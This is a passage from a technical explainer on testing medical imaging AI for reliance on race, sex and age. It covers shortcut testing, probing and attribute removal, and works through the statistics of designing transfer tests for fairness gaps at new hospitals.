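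Another check is whether an observed fairness gap comes from differences between the groups, such as age. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test set has the same imbalances as the training set. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set, picking some patients more than once and others not at all, so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and the rate of each disease. They set a cut-off that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20% and compared the groups before and after resampling.

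One of the model's tasks was to identify X-rays with no disease, so a false positive was an ill patient whom the model classified as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, this happened to 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients. After resampling, the rates were 21% and 20%. On CheXpert, the gap was three percentage points and disappeared after resampling.

Resampling did not narrow the gap between Black and White patients for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On CheXpert, the model found 71% of cases among Black patients and 77% among White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. The model was also worse at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it among Black patients than among White patients.

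In the worked example with groups A and B, the group-aware model's gap in true-positive rate came from its separate cut-offs, so making the illness equally common in both groups would not have closed it. So when a gap closes after resampling, as with the "no disease" task, different cut-offs for different races are an unlikely cause. If the gap remains, the model may be relying on race, but the disease may also look different in one group, or the diagnoses in the data may be less accurate for that group.

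Age probably explains part of the gap that resampling closed. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others, and the disease model tended to group younger patients with healthy ones. But this explanation does not help the hospital's real patients, who have not been resampled. A larger share of ill Black patients than of other ill patients will still be told they are healthy.

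Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other dataset and found much the same gaps. They took this as a sign that the test sets, rather than the models, were responsible. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both models could have learned the same link between race and pleural effusion, which was less common among Black patients than among White patients in both datasets (33% against 41% in CheXpert, 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR).

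A related check is whether disease scores rise with the attribute among healthy people alone. *Shortcut or Overlap?* found correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 between age and the scores for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the correlations were 0.26 to 0.30 on one set of eye photographs and 0.07 to 0.11 on another. These correlations show that the scores depend on age in some way, but not that the model has taken a shortcut, because ageing can change a heart or an eye that is still healthy.

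### Inspecting the features

One can tell scenario B from scenario C by looking at how the features are arranged. Glocker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces the network's 1,024 features with a few new axes, ordered by how much of the variation between patients each one captures. In a disease model, the first axis mostly separates ill patients from healthy ones. If racial groups also differ along that axis, the model is closer to scenario C.

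The disease model showed no clear pattern by race or sex along its first axis. Of the four comparisons tested there, only the one between Asian and Black patients was statistically significant (p = 0.019). In the network trained on disease, sex and race together, sex dominated the first axis, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. These axes are at right angles to each other, so the network could encode sex and race strongly while keeping them largely separate from disease. The network also detected disease about as well as the ordinary model.

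This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence for scenario B. The disease model's scores for pleural effusion still differed between Black patients and the other groups, which is consistent with the gap that remained after resampling. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race, but cautioned that their plots could miss weak links.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a *foundation model*, a large network that others adapt to their own tasks. This one was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The paper compared sexes and racial groups along the first three axes, which carried most of the disease information. The foundation model did worse than the ordinary disease model, with significant differences in ten of 12 comparisons,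 against four of 12.

Disease classifiers built on the foundation model also performed less evenly. Each classifier's score was its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Compared with each classifier's average across groups, the score for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients, and the score for "no disease" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. Overlapping features and unequal performance occurred together here, but one foundation model is not enough to tell whether the overlap caused the inequality.

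### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed a method called *shortcut testing*. Researchers train many versions of a model that encode an attribute such as race or gender to different degrees, then check whether the versions that encode it more strongly are less fair.

The developer adds a second prediction layer that predicts the attribute from the same features the disease layer uses. In training, each layer's errors produce corrections to the shared backbone, called gradients. The developer multiplies the attribute layer's corrections by a chosen number $\lambda$. In simplified form, each training step changes the backbone's weights $\theta$ by

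$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\, \nabla L_{\text{attribute}}\right),$$

where each $L$ is the error of one layer and $\eta$ is the size of the step. If $\lambda$ is positive, the backbone learns features that reveal the attribute. If it is zero, training proceeds as usual. If it is negative, the correction is reversed, and the backbone learns to hide the attribute. (Some developers use this reversal as a repair.)

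Brown and colleagues applied this to age in a model that detects pleural effusion, using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They tried 25 values of $\lambda$ and trained five models with each, making 125 in all. They measured three things for each model:

- **Encoding.** They froze the backbone and trained a probe to predict age, then recorded its average error in years. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years, and guessing the average age for everyone was off by 13.6. The ordinary disease model's probe was off by 11.9, so it encoded some age information.
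- **Unfairness.** They fitted curves for how the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age and averaged the steepness of the two. Zero means no steady change with age. A value of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of life.
- **Accuracy.** They left out models with an AUROC below 0.8, because a model that can barely detect the disease says little about fairness.

They then calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

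The sign of the correlation between encoding and unfairness depends on how encoding is measured. A larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding, so if stronger encoding goes with more unfairness, the correlation is negative. For race, the measure is the probe's AUROC, which is higher when encoding is stronger, so the same relationship gives a positive correlation.

| Model | Attribute | Correlation | p-value | Shortcut found? |
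|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, original data | Age | −0.22 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Pleural effusion, biased data | Age | −0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Pleural effusion, balanced data | Age | 0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | −0.18 | 0.07 | No |

Brown and colleagues used the biased and balanced datasets to test the method itself. In the original training data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. Brown and colleagues left out selected patients to widen this difference to 11.2 years in the biased dataset and remove it in the balanced one. As expected of a working test, the correlation became much stronger in the biased data and was no longer detectable in the balanced data. The models trained on biased data also had a slightly higher AUROC than those trained on the original data (0.90 against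 0.88), so AUROC did not reveal the bias.

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from relying on it, and that a probe measures only the encoding. Brown and colleagues selected models whose probes predicted age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The performance of models trained on balanced data changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data.

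For race, the team trained models to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays from Black and White patients. The more strongly a model encoded race, the more it violated equalized odds. Some of the 125 models were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so in this case relying on race had no benefit that would justify it. Yang and colleagues have since studied how encoding relates to unfairness across thousands of models.

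The acne model missed acne far more often in older patients than in younger ones, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on this gap. The model had seemed to use age as a shortcut because patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, it encoded age strongly, and its unfairness score was 0.058 to 0.076, several times that of the X-ray models. Acne may look different in older people, or there may have been too few older patients with acne to learn from, and hiding age from the model would not fix either problem.

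The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. On the original data, the correlation was −0.18 for acne and −0.22 for effusion, and only the second was significant at the usual threshold. These values are too close to support opposite conclusions about the two models. It is fairer to conclude that both models showed at most a weak shortcut, and that a weak shortcut cannot explain unfairness as large as the acne model's.

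Brown and colleagues also use "shortcut" to mean an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides what counts as considerable. In the worked example, using the group reduced the error rate from 11.2% to 10.4%, and two hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether that improvement is considerable.

The method detects a shortcut but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It can also mislead if varying $\lambda$ does not produce a wide range of encoding, or if some groups are too small to measure fairness reliably. It requires training more than a hundred models, which the developer can do but a hospital that bought a finished product cannot.

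### Removing the attribute from the features

It takes less compute to leave the backbone unchanged and subtract the attribute from its output. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 medical conditions. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, six foundation models and ten findings that a radiologist might report.

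Let $X$ be the table of features, with a row for each X-ray, and let $a$ be the attribute. A linear regression predicts each feature from the attribute alone. Call the table of predictions $\hat{X}(a)$. The researchers subtracted it from the features,

$$\tilde{X} = X - \hat{X}(a),$$

and trained a new linear classifier on what was left. Their measure of *dependence* is the resulting loss in performance:

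$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUROC}(X) - \text{AUROC}(\tilde{X}).$$

For an attribute with two values, such as sex as recorded in these data, the subtraction shifts the two groups so that their average features are the same. If the classifier was using the difference between those averages, its AUROC falls.

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUROC) | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
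| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but made almost no difference to the predictions. Heart failure was harder to read but mattered most. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes. Of sex, race and age, only age ranked near the top, with a dependence of 0.012.

The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in the data did predict dependence. The researchers measured this association with the *odds ratio*, the odds of the finding among people with the attribute divided by the odds among people without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The size of the odds ratio's logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence, and adding the strength of encoding raised that by less than one percentage point. The choice of foundation model made no detectable difference.

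A developer can calculate odds ratios from patient records before training a model, and use them to decide which attributes to examine first. The odds ratios have to come from local records, though. When Kim and colleagues predicted a model's dependence on an attribute for a finding left out of the analysis, their predictions were more accurate than a simple average for only six of the ten findings. All the main results also come from one hospital, where many patients were in emergency or intensive care.

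A dependence of 0.0015 for race does not rule out a gap of several points in true-positive rate at the cut-off a hospital uses, because AUROC changes little with this kind of reliance. In the worked example, the group-aware model's AUROC over all patients is 0.932 and the group-blind model's is 0.921. Removing the group therefore lowers AUROC by only about 0.01, yet it closes a 26-point gap in true-positive rate. If the prevalences were 24% and 16% instead of 30% and 10%, removing the group would lower AUROC by only 0.0016, almost exactly the figure Kim and colleagues found for race. The group-aware model would still find 66% of the ill people in group A and 57% in group B. X-ray models may not behave like this example.

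The same caution applies to the study's results on fairness. AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values, and removing race from the features barely changed this gap. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, made it slightly larger. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they look on an X-ray. This is plausible for gaps in AUROC, but as the worked example showed, comparing AUROC between groups can miss a model's reliance on race or gender altogether. At a fixed cut-off, Kim and colleagues found larger gaps by race and age, with false-positive rates differing by 14 to 17 points.

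Subtraction also removes only the linear trace of an attribute. A small neural network could still predict sex from the features afterward with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. A linear classifier cannot use what remains, but a more complex one might. To check whether this affected their ranking, the researchers repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear removal method. Heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race least.

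*Shortcut or Overlap?* reports a similar limit for another linear removal method. Age was still readable in every model tested after removal. The effect of removal also depended on the data as much as on the model. One model lost the most performance on one set of eye photographs and the least on another. Results for a foundation model therefore may not hold for a classifier that a hospital builds on it from its own records. Hospitals also often retrain the backbone, and Kim and colleagues tested only frozen ones.

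*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe on a frozen foundation model, CheXzero, with three experienced radiologists, who guessed the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The model encoded these attributes more strongly than the radiologists could recognise them. But when Kim and colleagues removed race from CheXzero, its AUROC fell by only 0.0013. The model may therefore make little linear use of race despite encoding it so strongly.

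### Counting detectors

Because the methods are imperfect, one option is to run all of them and see how many agree. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that does this with more than 20 methods. The researchers tested 13 that need only a model's features, the diagnoses and the attribute. Each method raises an alarm if its result passes a threshold, and the package counts the alarms.

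They first ran 12 of the methods on artificial features in which they had planted a difference between two groups, or none. Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when there was nothing to find:

- *bias direction*, which looks for an axis separating the groups' average features;
- *sufficient input subsets*, which looks for small sets of features that are enough to make a prediction;
- *demographic parity*, which compares how often the model flags each group.

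Four other methods never raised an alarm, however large the planted difference. Only the remaining five gave informative alarms in this experiment, and two of those raised constant false alarms when there were more features. Requiring at least seven alarms out of 12 eliminated the false alarms but missed the smallest planted difference.

On real chest X-rays, the raw counts are inflated because three of the 13 methods always raise an alarm. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 raised an alarm for sex, and six or seven for race. Without those three methods, the counts are three to five of ten for sex and three or four for race. On MIMIC-CXR, only two of the ten raised an alarm for race. Cajas and colleagues describe the adjusted agreement as moderate. The package did much better on photographs of celebrities' faces, where hair colour and makeup are closely tied to gender. Seven of the ten methods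 raised an alarm on those photographs.

For each foundation model, the methods that flagged age were exactly those that flagged race. Age and race are very different attributes, and Cajas and colleagues think the results match because every measurement was reduced to a yes or a no. This is a good reason to look at the measurements themselves.

In most of the foundation models, probes flagged sex but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race less linearly, so a simple probe would miss it. If so, a negative result would be less reassuring than Glocker and colleagues imply when they compare probing to a perfectly sensitive test. But Kim and colleagues' linear probes detected race on MIMIC-CXR, with an average AUROC of 0.83. They used 182,084 X-rays to compare Black with White patients, whereas Cajas and colleagues had about 1,300 and grouped together everyone who was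 not White. The small sample, coarse grouping and a strict threshold seem more likely to explain why their probes missed race. Evaluators still should not treat a negative result as proof that a model does not encode an attribute, especially when there are few patients.

Most of the 13 detectors measure encoding, meaning whether the features differ between groups. If ten of them agreed, it would be more certain that the features encode race or gender, but hardly more certain that the model relies on that information. Cajas and colleagues accept this limitation and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

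### Which check answers which question

The tests an evaluator can run depend on how much of the model they can access. A hospital that sees only a product's scores can resample its test set. It needs the model's features to probe them for race or gender or to remove that information, and it needs access to the whole training process for shortcut testing.

| Question | Check | Access needed | What it leaves open |
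|---|---|---|---|
| Do the features contain the attribute? | Probe, with an unrelated network for comparison | Features | Whether the model uses the attribute |
| Does a gap come from differences in age or disease rates? | Resampled test set | Scores | The cause of any gap that remains |
| Do groups differ along the features that separate ill from healthy? | Feature inspection | Features | Weak links, and real differences between groups |
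| Does stronger encoding make the model less fair? | Shortcut testing | Full training process | The amount of harm, and other causes of unfairness |
| Do predictions get worse without the attribute? | Removal | Features | Nonlinear use, and gaps at a particular cut-off |
| Which attributes deserve attention first? | Odds ratios | Patient records | Whether this model uses them |
| Do several methods detect the attribute? | Count of detectors, without those that always raise an alarm | Features | Whether the model uses the attribute |

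## Designing a transfer test

The checks described so far use data from the source population. They can suggest that a model relies on race or gender, but they cannot tell a hospital how many more ill people the model will miss among its own patients. A transfer test measures this directly. It has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, including its cut-off (also called the decision threshold).
2. Choose targets where the link between the attribute and the outcome is likely to differ from the source.
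3. Before seeing any results, decide which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a gap is acceptable.
4. Check that the sites record outcomes and groups in the same way, and collect enough people from each group.
5. Report each group's results in the source and in the target, with confidence intervals.
6. Test whether the gap has changed, as well as whether there is a gap in the target.

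Freezing the model means testing the exact version the hospital would install, with the same software for preparing inputs and the same rules for filling in missing values. A retrained copy is not a substitute, even one made from the same code and data, because a new random seed alone can change the errors on a new population, as it did in Ginjala and colleagues' speech-recognition study.

### Keeping or resetting the cut-off

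An evaluator can keep the source cut-off or choose a new one for the target population. Keeping it shows what would happen to patients if the hospital installed the model unchanged, while choosing a new one shows how well the model could do after a local adjustment.

Suppose the group-blind model from the worked example is used at a new hospital, where the measuring device reads 0.5 lower for everyone. This is the variant of the example where the illness shows up less clearly in group B.

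| | True-positive rate, group A | True-positive rate, group B | Gap (points) | False-positive rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 62.1% | 42.3% | 19.7 | 4.5% |
| Target, source cut-off | 42.3% | 24.4% | 17.9 | 1.4% |
| Target, cut-off lowered by 0.5 | 62.1% | 42.3% | 19.7 | 4.5% |

With the source cut-off, the gap narrows slightly, but the model now detects fewer than a quarter of the ill people in group B. Lowering the cut-off restores the source results exactly, because the new device changed only the scale. Evaluators should report the results with both cut-offs, because a hospital that saw only the first might reject a model that just needed a lower cut-off, and a hospital that saw only the second might install the model without lowering it.

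A model's scores often change meaning when it is used in a new setting. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise the standard views in a pregnancy scan. Only 19 reported calibration. Their median calibration error, roughly the difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right, was 0.08 on internal test data and 0.17 when the scanner, stage of pregnancy or image noise differed. These figures are not broken down by group, but they give reason to doubt that a score of 20% will mean the same risk in a new hospital.

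An evaluator who resets the cut-off has to state the rule used, such as matching the source's overall false-positive rate or flagging the same share of people. The gap between groups depends on the cut-off. In the source population above, lowering the cut-off from 0.69 to −0.5 would flag 93% of the ill people in group A and 84% in group B. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 9, but 31% of healthy people would also be flagged. A change in the gap after a reset may therefore be due only to the reset.

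The evaluator should choose the new cut-off on one set of target patients and test it on another, because a cut-off looks better than it is on the patients used to choose it. The cut-off should also be the same for every group, since giving each group its own is a way of repairing the model, and the test would then measure the effect of the repair.

### Choosing the target

Data from a second hospital are not always a good test of whether a model relies on race. If a disease is more common among Black patients at both hospitals, a model that relies on race can do well at both. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of links between occupation and gender, which are so widespread that data from a new setting may contain them too. A model that relies on them will then appear to work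 well there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that tests on new datasets capture the failures that would occur in real use. They compared the results of such tests with known failures of question-answering models.

Before the test, the evaluator can check the link between the attribute and the outcome by calculating their odds ratio from each site's records. In the worked example, the odds of illness in the source are 3.9 times as high in group A as in group B. Testing the model on a target with a similar odds ratio would reveal little about its reliance on the group, but a target with an odds ratio near 1, or below it as in the reversed population (0.26), would reveal much more.

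If possible, the evaluator should test the model on several targets, such as one with a different link but the same equipment and another with the same link but different equipment. If the gap changed only at the first, that would suggest the link was the cause, although establishing this takes causal tests. Real hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. A hospital that only wants to know whether it can use the model should test it on its own patients, whatever the link is there.

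### Deciding what to measure

The evaluator should first work out which error harms people. In screening for a serious disease, it is usually the missed case, but when a flag leads to surgery or a longer prison sentence, it is the false alarm. The names of the error rates can be misleading. In Glocker and colleagues' "no disease" task, missed cases were false positives because "no disease" was the positive label.

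A transfer test needs to measure calibration by group as well as error rates, because calibration failed in the worked example when the prevalences swapped.

An acceptable gap is easier to choose when it is expressed as a number of people. A gap of 5 points in true-positive rate means the model misses 50 more people out of every 1,000 who are ill. The acceptable number depends on what happens to those people next, for example whether a doctor is likely to find the disease a month later anyway.

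Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can miss a large gap. Suppose that a test includes 100 ill people from each of four groups, and the model finds this many of them:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 | 80 | 70% |
| White | 80 | 60 | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A model can show no gap by race and none by sex, yet miss twice as many Black women as Black men. Evaluators should list in advance the intersections where they have reason to expect a problem. They cannot list every combination, because the groups soon become too small to measure.

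Settling all this in advance matters because a test that compares several groups on several measures can easily show a gap by chance. With five groups and four measures, there are 20 results. If the model treated every group equally and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 64%. An evaluator who wanted a good report could also pick the measure with the smallest gap after seeing the results. None of the 78 studies in Lundström-Imanov and Günalp's review reported a preset limit on how large a gap would be acceptable.

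### Labels and groups that differ between sites

Differences in how two sites record the outcome can create an apparent fairness gap. Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, but at the target site a tenth of the people in group B recorded as ill are actually healthy. The model flags 80% of the truly ill and 20% of the wrongly labelled, so its measured true-positive rate in group B is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. The resulting 6-point gap comes entirely from the records. To check for this, doctors can re-examine a random sample of cases from each group at each site, using the same criteria and without seeing the model's output.

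Group categories can also be hard to compare across sites. Only nine of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies recorded ethnicity. Some of the nine used the women's own descriptions and others used census or registry data, and Lundström-Imanov and Günalp could not combine the results because the categories were incompatible. An evaluator can merge categories until they match across sites, but a merged category such as "non-White" may combine a group the model works well for with one it works badly for. It is better to use merged categories only to compare sites, and to report results for each site's own categories as well.

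Many records don't list the patient's race. Leaving those patients out is safe only if the model does equally well on them. To see how much they could change the result, the evaluator can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the model finds 160 of 200 ill people recorded as group B, a rate of 80%. Another 50 ill people have no recorded group, and the model finds 25 of them. If the 25 it missed all belong to group B and the others do not, the true rate in group B is 160 of 225, or 71%. If only the 25 it found belong to group B, the rate is 185 of 225, or 82%. When the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable results, the hospital needs to collect the missing data, for example by asking patients. Guessing race from names or postcodes narrows the range, but the guesses may be wrong for the same people the model gets wrong.

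### Testing the change in the gap

Every rate in the report needs a confidence interval, because a gap between small groups can easily arise by chance. If the model finds 80% of 50 ill people in group A and 70% of 50 in group B, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 27. With 290 ill people in each group, the same gap has an interval from 3 to 17. If some patients have several X-rays, the calculation has to treat each patient's images as a cluster, or the intervals will be too narrow.

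A gap in the target is not necessarily new. To find out whether the move changed it, the evaluator subtracts the source gap from the target gap. With $T$ for target and $S$ for source,

$$\Delta = (\text{TPR}_{A,T} - \text{TPR}_{B,T}) - (\text{TPR}_{A,S} - \text{TPR}_{B,S}).$$

If the four samples contain different people, the standard error of $\Delta$ is

$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where the sum runs over the four combinations of group and site, $p$ is the true-positive rate in each and $n$ is the number of ill people. The 95% interval is $\Delta$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

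A gap that is significant in the target but not in the source may not have changed. Suppose the gap is 5 points in the source and 8 in the target, each with a margin of error of 6 points. Only the target gap is significant. But the estimated change is 3 points with a margin of error of 8.5, so the gap may have grown by as much as 11.5 points or shrunk by as much as 5.5.

The report should give each group's rate as well as the change in the gap, because the gap can narrow when the model gets worse for one group.

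### How many people the test needs

The number of ill people in the smallest group usually decides what a test can detect. Suppose the model really finds 80% of ill people in group A and 70% in group B. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's *power*) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of ill people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 290,$$

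where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for a 5% level and 80% power.

If 5% of people have the illness, the test needs 5,800 people from each group to include 290 who are ill. If group B makes up a tenth of the hospital's intake, the hospital has to test 58,000 people in all. It can test fewer people by analysing every ill person in group A instead of just 290. Group A then contributes nine times as many ill people as group B, and the test needs only about 180 ill people from group B, which requires an intake of 36,000.

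Detecting a change in the gap from source to target requires more people because four rates are uncertain instead of two. If the model finds 80% of ill people in both groups at the source, but 80% in one group and 70% in the other at the target, the term in square brackets becomes 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.21, or 0.69. The test then needs about 540 ill people per group at each site, nearly twice as many. A developer with a very large source test set can measure the source gap almost exactly, so the target again needs only about 290 ill people per group.

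Showing that a gap is acceptably small is even harder. Suppose the hospital will accept a rate in group B up to 5 points below the rate in group A, and the true rate is 80% in both. The test then needs about 1,000 ill people in each group to have an 80% chance that the 95% interval rules out a larger shortfall.

| Aim | Ill people in each group | Total intake, if 5% are ill and group B is a tenth |
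|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap of 10 points | 290 | 58,000 |
| Detect a 10-point change in the gap | 540 at each site | 108,000 at each site |
| Show that group B is at most 5 points worse | 1,000 | 200,000 |

These totals rule out a prospective test at many hospitals, and testing an intersectional group such as Black women requires about twice the intake. But a true-positive rate depends only on people who are ill, so an evaluator can take confirmed cases from several years of records or from several hospitals. This works only if doctors found those cases without the model's help. Otherwise, the records will omit people the model missed. False-positive rates are much easier to measure because they depend on healthy people, who make up 5,510 of the 5,800 people in a group.

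A test that is too small can still rule out very large gaps, but a finding of "no significant difference" is not a reason to call the model fair. With 50 ill people in each group, the test would usually miss even a true gap of 10 points.

### Artificial targets

When no suitable hospital will share its data, an evaluator can build a target dataset from the source data, for example by resampling patients until the link between the attribute and the outcome is weaker or reversed, as Makar and D'Amour did with sex and pneumonia. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes a similar test on photographs, in which the link between gender and hair colour was the opposite of that in the training data, and the model's predictions reversed as well.

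Another way to test transfer is to plant a shortcut in the data. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) added an artificial feature to four datasets about heart disease, bank customers, law students and income. In the training data, the feature averaged 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else. In the test data, it averaged −1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else, which reversed its relationship to the outcome. The models they compared included logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and TabPFN, a network pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables.

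On the heart data, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 84% in an ordinary test to 49% with the reversed feature, while TabPFN's fell only from 96% to 87%. But on the law data, TabPFN's accuracy with the reversed feature was only 21%, so its resistance to the shortcut on the heart data did not carry over to the law data.

The fairness results are another reason to report error rates alongside a fairness gap. On the heart data, the shares of each group that logistic regression flagged in the ordinary test differed by about 0.2 for both age and sex. With the reversed feature, the average difference was 0.07, so the model became fairer by demographic parity, even though its predictions became no better than chance.

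Liu and colleagues also simulated poor recruitment by removing 70% of the people in certain subgroups, such as women with long working hours, from the training data. TabPFN then violated equalized odds more on the heart and income data, and less on the bank and law data, than when it was trained on an equally large sample without this bias. A developer who tested one dataset could not have predicted whether the violation would grow or shrink on another.

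An artificial target changes only one thing, so the evaluator knows what caused the result. Its main weakness is that everything else stays the same. Resampled X-rays still come from the same scanners and radiologists, and from patients referred by the same doctors, so a good result gives no assurance about a hospital where these differ. The evaluator also decides how strong the change is. A test with a reversed link can show that a model would fail if the link reversed, but not that the link is reversed anywhere. Liu and colleagues planted a feature other than race or sex, so their results are about shortcuts in general and do not show that any of the models relied on a protected attribute.

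Resampling also adds no new people. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 ill Black patients in a test set are over 70, and the evaluator resamples the group so that half are over 70. The result is about as precise as one from 190 patients, because it depends heavily on those 50. Repeating the resampling does not make it more precise.

### Why averages hide failures

A model can perform better on average than another and still do much worse for a small group. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's ill patients belong to group B and the rest to group A. One model finds 82% of the ill patients in group A and 50% in group B, for an average of 78.8%. Another finds 78% in both groups, so a hospital that chose by the average would install the first.

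MIT researchers found a related problem when they broke down the average results on widely used test datasets. In the MIT news story *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

Salaudeen and colleagues started from the common observation that models with higher accuracy in the source usually have higher accuracy in the target too. For each of several tasks, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which target examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the target on which models with higher source accuracy tended to have lower accuracy.

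For chest X-rays, the researchers trained models on four datasets to tell X-rays with a finding from those without, and used MIMIC-CXR as the target. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across the whole target, but −0.60 within a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about three quarters of the target. This was the largest subset the researchers found with a correlation of −0.3 or below. The largest they found in the other targets were 6% of a collection of sketches and 25% to 50% of each of the rest.

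The quotation in the news story overstates this result. The negative correlation means that models that did better on the source data tended to do worse on the subset, but the best model was not necessarily the worst one there. The algorithm chose each subset because the subset showed this reversal, and the subsets are not demographic groups. The 75% is not a share of patients whom doctors could identify in advance.

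Still, the subsets are not just noise, because the researchers found them using some of the models and confirmed the reversal on others. The reversal did not appear in random subsets or in subsets of the examples that most models got wrong. The X-ray subset also differed significantly from the full target in its mix of sex and race, and X-rays with certain abnormalities of the lining of the lungs made up 68% of it, compared with 61% of the full target. General-purpose models that combine images and text, which the researchers had not trained on the source data, did not show the reversal, and their correlation on the X-ray subset was 0.94.

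In a transfer test, a hospital should not choose between models by their accuracy on the source population or their average accuracy on the target population. It needs to report results by race and sex, but even that may not be enough, because some of the people a model fails may share a characteristic that nobody recorded.

### How often developers run such tests

Complete transfer tests are rare, at least in the field that Lundström-Imanov and Günalp reviewed. They covered 78 studies published between January 2015 and April 2026.

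| What the study reported | Studies (of 78) |
|---|---|
| A test at a centre that had not supplied training data | 27 (35%) |
| Results by the mothers' characteristics | 11 (14%) |
| The mothers' ethnicity | 9 (12%) |
| An acceptable fairness gap, set in advance | 0 |

A transfer test has to report results by group at a new site. In the review of fetal ultrasound models, only 11 studies compared groups, so at most 11 can have included such a test. These tests are needed because accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points at outside centres, and five of the 11 studies found significant gaps of more than 5 points by body-mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. The review covered only studies that also tried to explain the model's predictions or measure its uncertainty, so the shares may differ for other fetal ultrasound models.

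Regulatory approval is not a substitute for a transfer test. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) covers 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. These figures are about clinical trials, so a device without one may still have had a transfer test on stored data.

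### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act includes rules on testing in the intended population for systems it classes as high-risk, but as of December 2026 these rules do not yet apply. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires, and developers must examine the data for possible bias. Article 10 does not set an acceptable fairness gap or require a comparison between the source and target populations.

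The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. The Commission may limit some of the duties where a product law already gives equal protection. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older model for years without the Act requiring a test on its patients.

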